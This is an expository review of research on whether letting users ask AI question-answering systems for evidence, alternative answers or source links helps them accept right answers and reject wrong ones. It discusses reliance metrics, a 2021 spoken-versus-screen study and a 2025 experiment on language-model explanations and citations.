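# Letting users ask an AI system for more evidence or other answers, and whether it helps them rely on it appropriately

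## The proposal and how reliance is measured

Question-answering systems, such as voice assistants and chatbots, reply with an answer instead of a list of documents. Some of the answers are wrong, and users have little basis for judging them because they seldom know the right answer beforehand. One design meant to help them gives a short answer first and shows more only on request.

Suppose a user asks, "When was Milan founded?", and the system answers "1899". The user can then ask for three kinds of help. "Show me the evidence" brings up a passage from outside the model and its source, in this case an encyclopedia article on the football club AC Milan. "What else could it be?" brings up other candidate answers, such as a date around 600 BC for the city. "Could it be 1908?" lets the user propose an answer and have the system judge it. The system would reply that Inter, the rival club, was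 founded in 1908. A user who meant the city would notice the mistake on opening the article and would find the right date by asking for alternatives.

*Interactive Question Answering Systems* (Biancofiore, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2024) uses the Milan question as an example of ambiguity. The systems it reviews resolve ambiguity by asking the user a question, so someone who wants to know who sang "Money" must first say whether they mean the band. In a design built on follow-up requests, the system answers at once and the user decides whether to ask for anything further. González, Bansal and colleagues recommended this design in 2021, in a study that had circulated in 2020 as *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*.

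### Why let the user ask

Bansal and the computer scientist Daniel Weld had already argued for something similar in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018). They held that explanations of an AI system's output should be interactive, mainly because it is hard to make an explanation both easy to understand and faithful to what the system did. A complete trace of a neural network with millions of nodes would be faithful but far too complex for anyone to follow. Any simplification leaves something out, and the user cannot tell from it whether the missing part mattered. Weld and Bansal proposed letting users "drill down until they are satisfied".

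Weld and Bansal also drew on work in philosophy and psychology that treats explanation as a conversation. One of the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative talk is to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Listeners differ in what they need and in the alternative they have in mind. Suppose a program labels a picture an indigo bunting and gives the colour blue as its reason. That may satisfy someone who wondered why the bird isn't a chickadee, but someone who wondered why the picture doesn't show denim trousers needs to hear about the wings and the beak. Weld and Bansal thought that even an accurate model of the user would probably leave some concerns unanswered, and that a system should therefore take follow-up questions.

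Weld and Bansal's list of follow-ups includes "why didn't you predict class C?", which is close to "could it be X?", and "What made you believe this?", which sounds like a request for evidence. They proposed to answer the second question by showing the training examples that had most influenced the model. In their illustration, a program correctly labels a picture as a fish, and the user suspects that the label is based on the background. The user looks at the influential training pictures, then erases the background and runs the program again. This helps the user find out how the model works, whereas someone who asks when Milan was founded has the narrower problem of whether that one answer is right. Weld and Bansal offered their scheme as a vision, without an experiment.

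Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, later argued that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that people can use them to verify the answer. For example, if a program reports that a maze has a way out, the user must either believe it or solve the maze, but if the program also draws the path, the user can check it in moments. Most explanations in the literature, such as highlighting the words that influenced a classifier, allow no such check. Fok and Weld tabulated 29 combinations of study and task. In five of them the explanation allowed verification, and in all five the person and the system together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the answer and the system's confidence. Fok and Weld sorted the combinations themselves after the results were known, so the pattern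 fits their theory but is a weak test of it. The pattern still favours the design, because they count factual questions answered from trusted sources among the rare tasks where a short extract lets people check the answer.

However, checking evidence takes time and attention. When González and colleagues had evidence read aloud, a single sentence took about 15 seconds and a longer passage 30 to 40, and a listener cannot skim. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people who are short of time or attention may stop checking altogether and accept what the system gives them. Extra text can also persuade people without informing them. Weld and Bansal cite a psychological finding that merely presenting an explanation for a claim makes people think the claim is more likely to be true. Showing evidence only on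 request spares users the extra effort and the persuasive effect unless they ask for it. But users who suspect nothing have no reason to ask, and a confident wrong answer may not make them suspicious.

### Reliance and trust

The design works if it helps people rely on the system appropriately, which means accepting its answers when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. An experimenter can observe all of these behaviours.

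Trust is an attitude. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) adopts a definition from research on automation, in which trusting an agent means, roughly, expecting it to help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose. Trust tends to increase reliance, but one can occur without the other. For example, someone may distrust their bank adviser but still conclude that following the advice is their best option, or trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) adds that time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect reliance, so trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Questionnaires are therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do.

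Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a system and how reliable it is, but it isn't enough for appropriate reliance. A person who knows that a system is right nine times in ten, and therefore accepts everything, has perfectly calibrated trust but accepts all of its errors. This is arguably sensible, since they cannot tell which answers are wrong. Fok and Weld distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the answer turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether accepting it was a good bet. The definitions above are outcome-graded, which suits a design meant to help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

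### Counting correct decisions

Three numbers are enough to work out how often people decide correctly. Let p be the system's accuracy, a the rate at which people accept its right answers, and b the rate at which they accept its wrong ones. A decision is correct if the person accepts a right answer, which happens in a share p·a of all cases, or rejects a wrong one, which happens in a share (1 − p)(1 − b). So

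share of correct decisions = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b).

Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right. Ann accepts 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones (a = 0.9, b = 0.5). She correctly accepts 81 answers and correctly rejects 5, for 86 correct decisions, fewer than the 90 she would have made by accepting everything. Ben accepts 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones (a = 0.95, b = 0.2), so he makes 85.5 + 8 = 93.5 correct decisions on average.

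Ann catches half the errors, but judging answers one by one beats accepting them all only if a person catches more wrong answers than they reject right ones, that is, if (1 − p)(1 − b) is greater than p(1 − a). With 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, rejecting 1% of the right answers cancels the gain from catching 9% of the wrong ones. The more accurate the system, the harder it is for the user to improve on it. A user who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones at all, so that a equals b, never improves on a system that is right more than half the time. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, a system is right 70% of the time, and a person who accepts 70% of its recommendations at random ends up with 58% correct decisions.

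Real users can do about as badly. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from a language model that was right about 75% of the cars. The 60 participants who saw only the model's overall verdict accepted 67.8% of its right advice and 56.2% of its wrong advice. The formula gives 61.8% correct decisions, 13 points below what they would have scored by agreeing every time. Another 60 saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, with an explanation for each verdict. They made 66.9% correct decisions, but mostly because they agreed with the model more often, accepting 77.4% of its right advice and 64.6% of its wrong advice. Agreeing more often raises the score when the advice is usually right.

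This is a reason to look at a and b separately, not only at the total. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance conflates how often people follow a system with how well they choose when to follow it. The car buyers, for example, scored below the model alone, which suggests that they relied on it too little, but they also accepted more than half of its errors, which suggests that they relied on it too much. Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They then distinguish the loss caused by following the system too often or too rarely from the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases. Evidence on request mainly addresses the second kind of loss, so if it works, b should fall without much of a fall in a.

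The size of the fall depends on how often users ask for evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that users accept half of the wrong answers when they see no evidence and a tenth when they do, and that they ask for evidence on one wrong answer in five. Then b is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. If they also accept 95% of right answers from a system that is right 90% of the time, 91.3% of their decisions are correct. The figure would be 90.5% if nobody asked and 94.5% if everybody always did, so they get only a fifth of the possible gain.

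The formula treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad, though accepting a wrong dose of a drug is worse than looking up a right one again. If each right answer accepted earns one point and each wrong answer accepted loses five, Ann scores 81 − 25 = 56, which is more than the 90 − 50 = 40 scored by someone who accepts everything. The formula also treats each answer as either right or wrong, but Ibrahim and colleagues note that answers from language models can be partly right. Finally, correctly rejecting an answer only gives the user the right one when there are just two options, as with the car prices. A user who rightly rejects 1899 still doesn't know when Milan was founded, and could ask for other candidates.

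### When people answer first

Acceptance rates do not reveal whether the system changed anyone's mind. A person who accepts a right answer may have known it already. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer alone, then see the advice, then answer again, and they count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right. Two measures come out of this:

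- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

RAIR and RSR both range from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal. Someone who always switches to the AI's answer when they disagree with it scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and someone who never switches scores the reverse.

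Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures with 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. RAIR was 38.9% when the system highlighted the words its answer was based on and 29.6% when it didn't, a difference of borderline statistical significance. RSR hardly differed (69.5% with highlighting, 71.9% without). So the highlighting seems to have made people more willing to accept good advice, but not noticeably more willing to accept bad advice.

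The two sets of measures can make the same behaviour look quite different. Without highlighting, people in the hotel experiment were right 55.5% of the time on their own. If that rate was the same whether the advice was right or wrong, and nobody dropped an answer the system had confirmed, they ended up agreeing with roughly 69% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. The 60% overreliance rate seems much worse than the 72% RSR, but most of it comes from cases where the person and the system made the same mistake. RAIR and RSR exclude those cases, so they miss any harm a system does by confirming a false belief. This omission matters once users start suggesting their own answers.

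Asking people for a first answer also changes the situation under study. Schoeffer and colleagues object that people may anchor on their initial guess, and that in many real settings nobody makes one. Someone who asks a chatbot when Milan was founded, for example, may have no guess. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure reliance. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), ten judged it by whether people accepted right and wrong advice, ten used RAIR and RSR, and two used a third scheme. Converting results between the first two measures requires knowing how often people were right before they saw the advice, which experiments that show the advice from the start do not record.

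## Spoken and on-screen answers: the 2021 study behind the proposal

The recommendation to let users ask for more came from an experiment in *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2021). Participants accepted or rejected a system's answers to factual questions. The amount of evidence given with each answer varied, but participants could not ask for more evidence or other answers. Some heard the answers, as they would from a voice assistant, and others read them on a screen. "Open-domain QA" means answering questions from a large, general collection of documents, in this case Wikipedia.

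### How the system chose an answer

The system followed a design that Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues had published in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020). It works in two stages. First, a retriever looks for passages that may contain the answer. Karpukhin and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each, and a neural network turned every passage into a list of 768 numbers. A second network does the same with the question. The retriever then multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results:

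similarity(question, passage) = E_Q(question) · E_P(passage),

where E_Q and E_P are the two networks. Training raises this score for passages that answer the question. The retriever can therefore match "bad guy" in a question with "villain" in a passage, which a search for shared words would probably miss.

In the second stage, another network reads up to 100 of the best-matching passages. It scores how likely each passage is to contain the answer, and how likely each short stretch of words in the passage is to be the answer. González and colleagues multiplied the two scores and chose the words with the highest product as the answer.

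This system was the best of its kind in 2020, when its answer exactly matched the expected one on 41.5% of a standard set of Google queries, but it is now outdated. The experiment was easy to run because the system copied every answer from a passage and so always had a passage to show. A chatbot that writes answers from what it learned in training may have no passage to show.

The system also needed a confidence figure to show to users. Networks like this one can turn their raw scores into probabilities, but the probabilities are often too high. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, proposed a simple correction called temperature scaling. If the candidate answers have raw scores z₁, z₂, …, zₙ, then

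confidence in answer i = exp(zᵢ/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T)].

The temperature, T, is a single number that developers choose to make the probabilities fit best on a set of questions whose answers they know. If three candidates have raw scores of 3, 2 and 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9% with T = 1, and 51%, 31% and 19% with T = 2. A higher temperature makes the system less confident but never changes the order of the candidates, so the top answer stays the same. On one image classifier, the correction cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5 percentage points to 1.3. The method has stayed in use longer than the question-answering model, and *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) is a recent study of its properties.

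González and colleagues calibrated the ten highest-ranked answers to each question, so the system already had a probability for each, though users saw only the first. Iyer, Min and colleagues (2020), in *RECONSIDER*, counted how often the same kind of model had the right answer on its list. The right answer came first for 40.3% of questions, and was among the top five for 49.5%, the top ten for 50.9% and the top 25 for 62.4%. So when the first answer was wrong, the next nine entries included the right one only about 18% of the time, and the next 24 about 37% of the time. A list of ten different answers would do somewhat better, because several entries can repeat one answer from different passages. But a user of this system who asked "what else could it be?" would usually have got only more wrong answers.

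### The experiment

González and colleagues recruited 525 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and put 75 in each of seven conditions. In five of the conditions people heard one of the following:

- the answer alone
- the answer and the system's confidence
- the answer, the confidence and the sentence that the answer came from
- the answer, the confidence and the whole passage around that sentence
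- the answer, the confidence and a summary that the researchers had written, which was as long as the single sentence but took in more of the passage

In the other two conditions, people read either the sentence or the whole passage on a screen, again with the answer and the confidence. The evidence always came with the title of the Wikipedia article. For example, one question was how many seasons the television series *Marco Polo* has. The system answered "two" with 41% confidence, and according to the evidence sentence, Netflix had cancelled the series after two seasons.

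Each person judged 40 answers, the first four of which did not count. The questions came from real Google searches, and the researchers chose them so that the system answered exactly half correctly. Someone who accepted every answer, or who guessed, would therefore make the correct decision 50% of the time. Besides a fixed $10, people earned 15 cents for each right answer they accepted and lost 15 cents for each wrong one. They neither earned nor lost money by rejecting an answer, so it paid to accept one only if it was more likely right than wrong. The rules forbade looking anything up.

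The researchers also excluded questions that would have made the results harder to interpret, and this favored evidence more than ordinary use would. They dropped cases where the system had found the right answer in an irrelevant passage, as well as ambiguous questions, such as when *King Kong* came out, since several films and video games have that name. The question about the founding of Milan would have been excluded for the same reason, although other candidate answers seem most useful for ambiguous questions.

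### What people accepted

| What people got | Correct decisions | Median time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken: answer alone | 57.2% | 10.2 s |
| Spoken: with confidence | 68.1% | 9.4 s |
| Spoken: with confidence and one sentence | 75.6% | 24.3 s |
| Spoken: with confidence and a summary | 71.3% | 24.4 s |
| Spoken: with confidence and the passage | 70.4% | 44.9 s |
| On screen: with confidence and one sentence | 74.7% | 10.4 s |
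| On screen: with confidence and the passage | 77.6% | 16.1 s |

People who heard only the answer did little better than chance. Also hearing the system's confidence added 11 points, and one sentence of evidence added another 7.5. Both gains were statistically significant. Stating the confidence takes almost no time, so evidence is worth the listener's time only if it helps more than confidence alone. The spoken passage did not clearly help more, since its lead of about two points over confidence alone could easily be due to chance.

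The sentence reduced both kinds of mistake. Listeners accepted 40% of wrong answers when they heard only the confidence and 34% when they also heard the sentence. Since half of the answers were right, the formula for correct decisions implies that they accepted about 76% of right answers without the sentence and about 85% with it. The sentence therefore reduced underreliance somewhat more than overreliance. The spoken passage and the summary also made people accept more right answers, but neither reliably made them accept fewer wrong ones.

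On screen, people accepted 32% of wrong answers when shown the sentence and 30% when shown the passage. Both rates are significantly lower than the 40% among listeners who heard answers with only the confidence. But the study didn't test on-screen answers without evidence, so part of the difference may come from reading instead of listening.

These percentages can't be used to predict how helpful evidence would be with a more accurate system. If a system is right more than about 82% of the time, someone who accepts 85% of its right answers and 34% of its wrong ones does worse than someone who accepts every answer. However, people would probably reject fewer answers from a better system.

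The participants may also have been more cautious than ordinary users. Their instructions said the bonus might show as negative during the task, so they could apparently watch it change and learn how often the system was wrong. Someone who asks an assistant a question at home doesn't get this feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people trusted a language model's advice from the start and did not significantly adjust to how good it was unless they learned the right answers.

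### Why a longer passage hurt listeners

Participants made the correct decision 77.6% of the time when they read the passage on screen and 70.4% of the time when they heard it, a significant difference. González and colleagues attribute the difference to how people take in speech. A reader can skip ahead, dwell on a phrase or go back to compare the passage with the question, while a listener has to follow at the speaker's pace and remember the question, the answer and the beginning of the passage until the end. Participants could replay the audio, but research on second-language learners suggests that hearing something again helps some people less than rereading it.

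Leahy and Sweller (2016), in *Cognitive load theory and the effects of transient information*, report a similar result from an experiment on teaching people to read contour maps. They gave the same instructions as speech or as text. Long instructions worked better as text. Short ones worked about equally well in both forms, and when the researchers shortened them further, speech worked better. So speech can work better than text, but it loses that advantage when there is too much to remember.

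Duration doesn't fully explain the difference, though. The summary took as long to hear as the single sentence, yet people who heard the summary made correct decisions 71.3% of the time, compared with 75.6% for the single sentence. This difference was also significant. They also rated the summary as longer. González and colleagues suggest that it packed too much information into the time. In the *Marco Polo* example, the summary added that the series had lost 200 million dollars, which was irrelevant to how many seasons it had. The summary may also have been less convincing because the system introduced it as its own and not as something it had found in Wikipedia.

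People reading on screen did better with the passage than with the single sentence (77.6% against 74.7%), but the difference was not statistically significant. The safer conclusion is that the extra text did not make them do worse. More than 85% of readers thought the passage was the right length, compared with 30% of those who heard it.

### From users' comments to the recommendation

At the end, the researchers asked people how the system could improve. Of those who heard the passage and left a usable comment, 78% wanted shorter responses. In the other four evidence conditions, 20% to 45% wanted to see several sources for an answer, and 10% to 35% wanted more detail only when the system was unsure. Only 17% of commenters who heard the sentence asked for other candidate answers, and 10% or less did in every other condition.

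These figures come from few people. After the researchers excluded remarks such as "can't think of anything to improve", 175 comments remained, or about 25 per condition. Fewer than ten people in the whole experiment seem to have asked for more than one answer. People's opinions about what would help them are also weak evidence of what does help. In every condition except the one with the answer alone, at least 80% found the responses helpful, although results in those conditions differed by up to ten points.

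In their comments, users asked for more sources, but each source adds text, and added text had made listeners worse at the task. Putting more information into one sentence had not worked either. Every condition had also fixed the amount of detail in advance for all users and all questions. González and colleagues therefore recommended that a system give a concise explanation first and let users request more evidence, more sources or other candidate answers, an idea they took from Weld and Bansal. They also mentioned an alternative in which the system adjusts its explanations to its own confidence.

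The 2021 study did not test the recommendation. None of its 525 participants could request anything, and none were given a second source or a second candidate answer. The experiment supports one part of the design fairly well, which is what to say first. The answer alone is a poor start, at least in speech, because people who heard only that could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. People did much better when they were also given one sentence of evidence, the confidence and the article's title.

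The experiment gives less support for playing the whole passage when a listener asks for more. People who heard the whole passage did worse than those who heard one sentence, and a listener who asks for it still has to sit through it. Someone who has chosen to hear more may listen more closely, but nobody measured that. A second short sentence, from another source, might serve listeners better than the rest of the first passage.

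### Two errors that more information might have exposed

People tended to believe the same wrong answers, on about 30% of the questions. González and colleagues sorted these cases by what had gone wrong and found that in 60 to 65% of them, the evidence made the answer sound plausible without confirming it. For example, when asked who the patron saint of adoptive parents is, the system answered Saint Anthony of Padua, with 37% confidence, and quoted a sentence saying that he was a Portuguese priest and Franciscan friar. The right answer is Saint William of Perth. The quoted sentence makes Anthony a plausible patron saint, but it doesn't mention adoption.

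More text about Anthony might not have exposed the error, because at best it would still not have mentioned adoption, and people easily overlook what is missing. A source about patron saints of adoption would have settled the matter if it named William. In *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of supplying such a missing fact. Their questions took two passages to answer, such as which non-Swedish actress starred in *The Light Between Oceans*. A system answered "Alicia Vikander" and showed a passage about the film, which did not mention that Vikander is Swedish. Each of the 95 participants judged ten answers, three of them wrong. They accepted 61% of the wrong answers without the second passage and 47% with it. They accepted just under 90% of the right answers either way.

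So the right extra evidence can reduce overreliance without causing underreliance. But people still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers when they saw the decisive passage, and the passage made them more confident in their mistaken judgments. Goyal and colleagues chose passages they knew contained the missing fact, but a real system cannot guarantee that its passages will. One group sometimes got a passage that was on topic but did not help answer the question. With those passages, people accepted only 74% of right answers, compared with 93% when the passage was useful. Asking for more evidence can therefore lead people to reject right answers if the system has no useful passage to show.

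A list of other answers would have exposed the patron-saint error if it had included William of Perth with a passage about adoption. The chance of finding the right answer among the next nine entries was less than one in five, based on figures from Iyer and colleagues. A list of other saints with equally uninformative biographies might still have warned the user that the system was guessing. The 37% confidence was already a warning, since an answer with that confidence is more likely to be wrong than right.

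In another 30 to 35% of cases, the evidence shared words with the question and people missed what it meant. For example, the system answered 30, with 60% confidence, when asked how many teams are in baseball's National League. Its evidence was that "a total of 30 teams play in the National League" and the American League, with 15 in each. The right answer, 15, was in the sentence that people read or heard, so more of the same passage would have added little, though a source about the National League alone would have contradicted the system's answer directly. Of the commenters who had read the passage on screen, 40% asked for key words to be highlighted. But when Goyal and colleagues highlighted the sentences that mattered, people accepted 46% of wrong answers, compared with 47% without highlighting.

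A second candidate answer looks more promising here. The system scored every short stretch of words in the passage, so "15" may well have ranked high, although González and colleagues do not report the ranking. A user who saw 15 next to 30, with the same sentence supporting both, would have had to work out which number belonged to the National League. But the user would have had to ask for the second answer, and had less reason to ask than with Saint Anthony, because the first answer had 60% confidence rather than 37% and came with a sentence that seems to repeat the question.

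## Short answers, explanations and source links: an experiment with 308 people

Participants in the 2021 experiment could not ask for anything, so it did not show how often people would ask for more or whether asking would help them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) came closer to answering both questions in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, which studied language models that write their answers instead of copying them from a passage. They first watched 16 people question ChatGPT freely. They then showed 308 people prepared answers, some on their own and some with an explanation, source links or both, and recorded which answers people accepted and when they wanted to ask more.

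An explanation here is text that gives reasons why the answer is correct. It does not have to describe how the model reached the answer, though nine of the 16 people in the first study thought ChatGPT's explanations did so to some degree.

### Sixteen people question ChatGPT

In June 2024, each of the 16 people got a general question (such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo), a health or legal question, and a mathematical puzzle. They could send ChatGPT as many messages as they liked and open any sources it gave, but could not search the web themselves. Afterwards they answered the same three questions again with a list of sample follow-up prompts, including "Explain step by step", "Provide an explanation with supporting sources" and "I think you are wrong. Try again".

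In the first round, ChatGPT's first reply was right in 34 of the 48 tasks and wrong in 13, and in one task it gave no answer. People accepted 33 of the 34 right replies and nine of the 13 wrong ones, so underreliance was rare and overreliance was common.

The sample prompts changed what people asked for more than what they concluded. ChatGPT usually gave no sources at the time unless someone asked, and few people thought to ask. Sources appeared in 17 of 48 tasks in the first round and 30 of 47 in the second (one person ran out of time). The final answer changed in only three of the 47, each time from wrong to right, but most answers were already right and only about 11 needed correcting. In two of the three cases, ChatGPT gave the right answer the second time. Only one person corrected a mistake that ChatGPT had repeated, after several rounds of questions.

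People's confidence changed more often than their answers. It rose in 19 of the 47 tasks and fell in eight. Some people felt surer partly because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times, but this is weak evidence because a model can repeat a mistake. A change in ChatGPT's answer is also hard to interpret, because models sometimes change their answers just because a user challenges them.

Sources seem to have been more useful. Over both rounds, people gave 11 correct answers despite a wrong answer from ChatGPT, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. One puzzle asked how many grains of rice end up on the last square of a Go board if each square gets twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and one participant believed its answer until they looked at the sources. In four other tasks, people checked sources and still accepted a wrong answer.

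This is a poor test of follow-up questions, and Kim and colleagues meant it only to suggest what to study next. All participants did the prompted round second, on questions they had already answered, so they may have stuck to their first answers. They were also thinking aloud on a video call with a researcher, which probably made them more diligent than usual. When ChatGPT gave sources, participants checked them 64% of the time.

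### Eight versions of an answer

For the second study, in August 2024, Kim and colleagues recruited 308 adults in the United States to answer factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional system described as similar to ChatGPT. They varied three things about Theta's replies:

- the answer was right or wrong
- an explanation was present or absent
- three source links were present or absent

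This is called a 2×2×2 design because it combines three features with two settings each, giving eight versions. Each person answered eight questions, one with each version. The researchers randomly matched questions with versions, so differences in how people responded to the versions are unlikely to come from differences between people or questions.

One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The correct answer without an explanation was a single sentence saying no. The explanation added that Brazil has roughly 213 million people and the continent about 440 million. The links appeared as plain web addresses, so users had to open another page to see any evidence.

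The researchers generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was right and, separately, why the wrong answer was right. For example, ChatGPT explained why food takes about seven seconds to travel from the mouth to the stomach, which is correct, and also why it takes 30 seconds. Both explanations described the muscle contractions that push food down the oesophagus, and neither would help a reader who didn't already know the answer tell which was right.

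The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, taking surprising facts from two children's books and keeping 12 questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would have done better than the pilot group. The researchers did not tell participants that Theta was right only half the time, or which answers were correct. Everyone got the same pay however well they did, unlike in the 2021 experiment, where accepting a wrong answer cost money.

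### What people accepted

| Theta's reply | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Wanted to ask more when right | Wanted to ask more when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 71.4% | 65.3% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| With source links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 34.4% | 47.1% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 12.7% | 25.6% |

People who saw only the answer accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This is due to the choice of questions, because a wrong answer sounds more plausible when the truth is surprising. The overreliance rates are therefore probably higher than for ordinary questions, and the differences between versions are more informative than the rates.

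Explanations made people accept 11 points more of the right answers and about five points more of the wrong ones, as one would expect if the explanations were persuasive whether or not the answer was true. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, by Si, Goyal and colleagues, had reported a similar problem in an experiment where 80 people checked claims. Those who read a model's explanations were faster than those who used a search engine and about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong.

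Source links were more useful, as people who saw them accepted six percentage points more of the right answers and ten fewer of the wrong ones. The gain on right answers was not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two effects was. Adding an explanation to the links undid most of the benefit for wrong answers, raising their acceptance from 68.2% to 76.9%, close to the rate for answers shown alone.

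Whether links work better alone or with an explanation depends on how accurate the system is. With Theta right half the time, the formula for correct decisions gives 44.5% for bare answers, 47.7% with an explanation, 52.6% with links and 51.5% with both. Always agreeing with Theta would have given 50%. If people accepted answers from a better system at the same rates, links alone would lead to more correct decisions than the combination only if the system was right less than about 57% of the time. At 90% accuracy, the combination would give 74% correct decisions and links alone 69%, both far below the 90% from accepting everything. These are not forecasts, because people would probably accept more answers from a system that accurate.

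### When people wanted to ask more

After each reply, people could write a follow-up question or tick a box saying they were satisfied. When the answer was right, 71.4% wrote a question after an answer alone, 28.2% after an answer with an explanation and 12.7% after an answer with an explanation and links. Theta never replied to the questions, so the experiment cannot show whether asking would have helped.

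This is encouraging for a design that gives a short answer first, since it depends on users wanting more. If the system explains itself at once, most users stop asking. Explanations seem to satisfy people without helping them notice errors. When answers came with an explanation, users were about as likely to ask for more after a right answer (28.2%) as after a wrong one (27.6%). González and colleagues recommended starting with a concise explanation. A single sentence of evidence might leave users more curious than a long explanation does, but Kim and colleagues did not test anything between a bare sentence and a paragraph of up to 180 words.

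People were slightly less likely to ask a question after a wrong bare answer than after a right one, so they seem to have asked because the answer lacked detail, not because they doubted it. They wanted to ask noticeably more often after wrong answers only when links were provided. The difference was 13 points, with or without an explanation. Some had evidently seen that the links didn't fit, including one who wrote that none of the sources mentioned gorillas, the subject of the question.

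Many of the questions would not have exposed an error. Kim and colleagues sorted 200 of them, drawn from all the versions, into groups that could overlap. In total, 61% were about related matters, such as the best time of year to dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, 28.5% asked for sources or explanations, and 14.5% expressed doubt or disagreement. If the mix was the same after wrong bare answers, about 19% of people would have asked for sources or reasons. That is close to the one in five assumed in the first section's illustration, where users got only a fifth of the possible gain. The true share is probably higher, because people have more reason to ask for support after a bare answer. Asking "what else could it be?" would have been little use, since the original question already named or implied the only other answer.

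People who accepted a wrong answer wanted to follow up 33.4% of the time, compared with 67.5% for those who rejected it. The people who most needed to ask were therefore less likely to want to. Doubt probably led people to reject the answer and to question it, so evidence given on request would go mainly to users who are already suspicious.

Writing a question in a survey is also easier than pursuing one in ordinary use. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify users' replies to checkable claims in 368,644 exchanges with real chatbots. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these exchanges. The sample excludes answers that got no reply, so the share of all answers that users question is smaller.

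### Who opened the links

People clicked at least one link in 22% to 28% of the replies that had links, depending on the version. They did not click more often when the answer was wrong. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked, and 45 clicked all four times they had the chance. Those 45 people, about a seventh of the sample, account for 57% of the replies in which anyone clicked.

Other studies report even less checking. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let people ask a chatbot their own questions. People checked the citations for only 9.8% of the answers that had any, and 42% of the participants checked at least once. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) found that all nine chat systems they examined in July 2025 placed references within the text. So users now often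 get sources without asking, but they rarely open them. When 12 students used the nine systems to answer set questions, their click rate was highest with ChatGPT, at only about 12%. *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic* quotes a Pew Research Center analysis which found that people clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in just 1% of visits to pages that had one.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people answered 60.1% of questions correctly when they clicked a source link, compared with 49.2% when they had links but didn't click. When Theta, the AI system, was wrong, the figures were 37.0% and 24.2%. People chose whether to click, so these differences don't show that opening links prevented errors. Careful people may be more likely both to open links and to think hard about the question, and might have done better even without links. Or people may have opened links because they already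 doubted an answer, and would have rejected it anyway.

People's ratings fit this second possibility. They rated Theta's justification 4.58 out of 7 when they had clicked and 5.08 when they had not. But they may have lowered their rating because of what they read after clicking. Ding and colleagues likewise found that people trusted an answer less when they had checked its citations. They took this to mean that distrust leads people to check, but their data are also consistent with checking causing the distrust. An experiment could separate the two explanations by randomly choosing who has to open a link.

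Kim and colleagues randomly assigned whether a reply had links, so the links caused the fall in overreliance on answers given without an explanation. It is less clear how they did so when so few people open them. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study that put evidence directly alongside an AI system's explanations, suggests that the credibility of the linked sites matters more than their content. A study described in CJR, a journalism magazine, offers some support for this. People in that study scanned citations for outlets such as CNN and took a familiar name as a reason to trust the answer, often without clicking. But in Kim and colleagues' experiment, wrong answers also came with links to respectable sites, so credibility alone should have made people accept more of them, and they accepted fewer.

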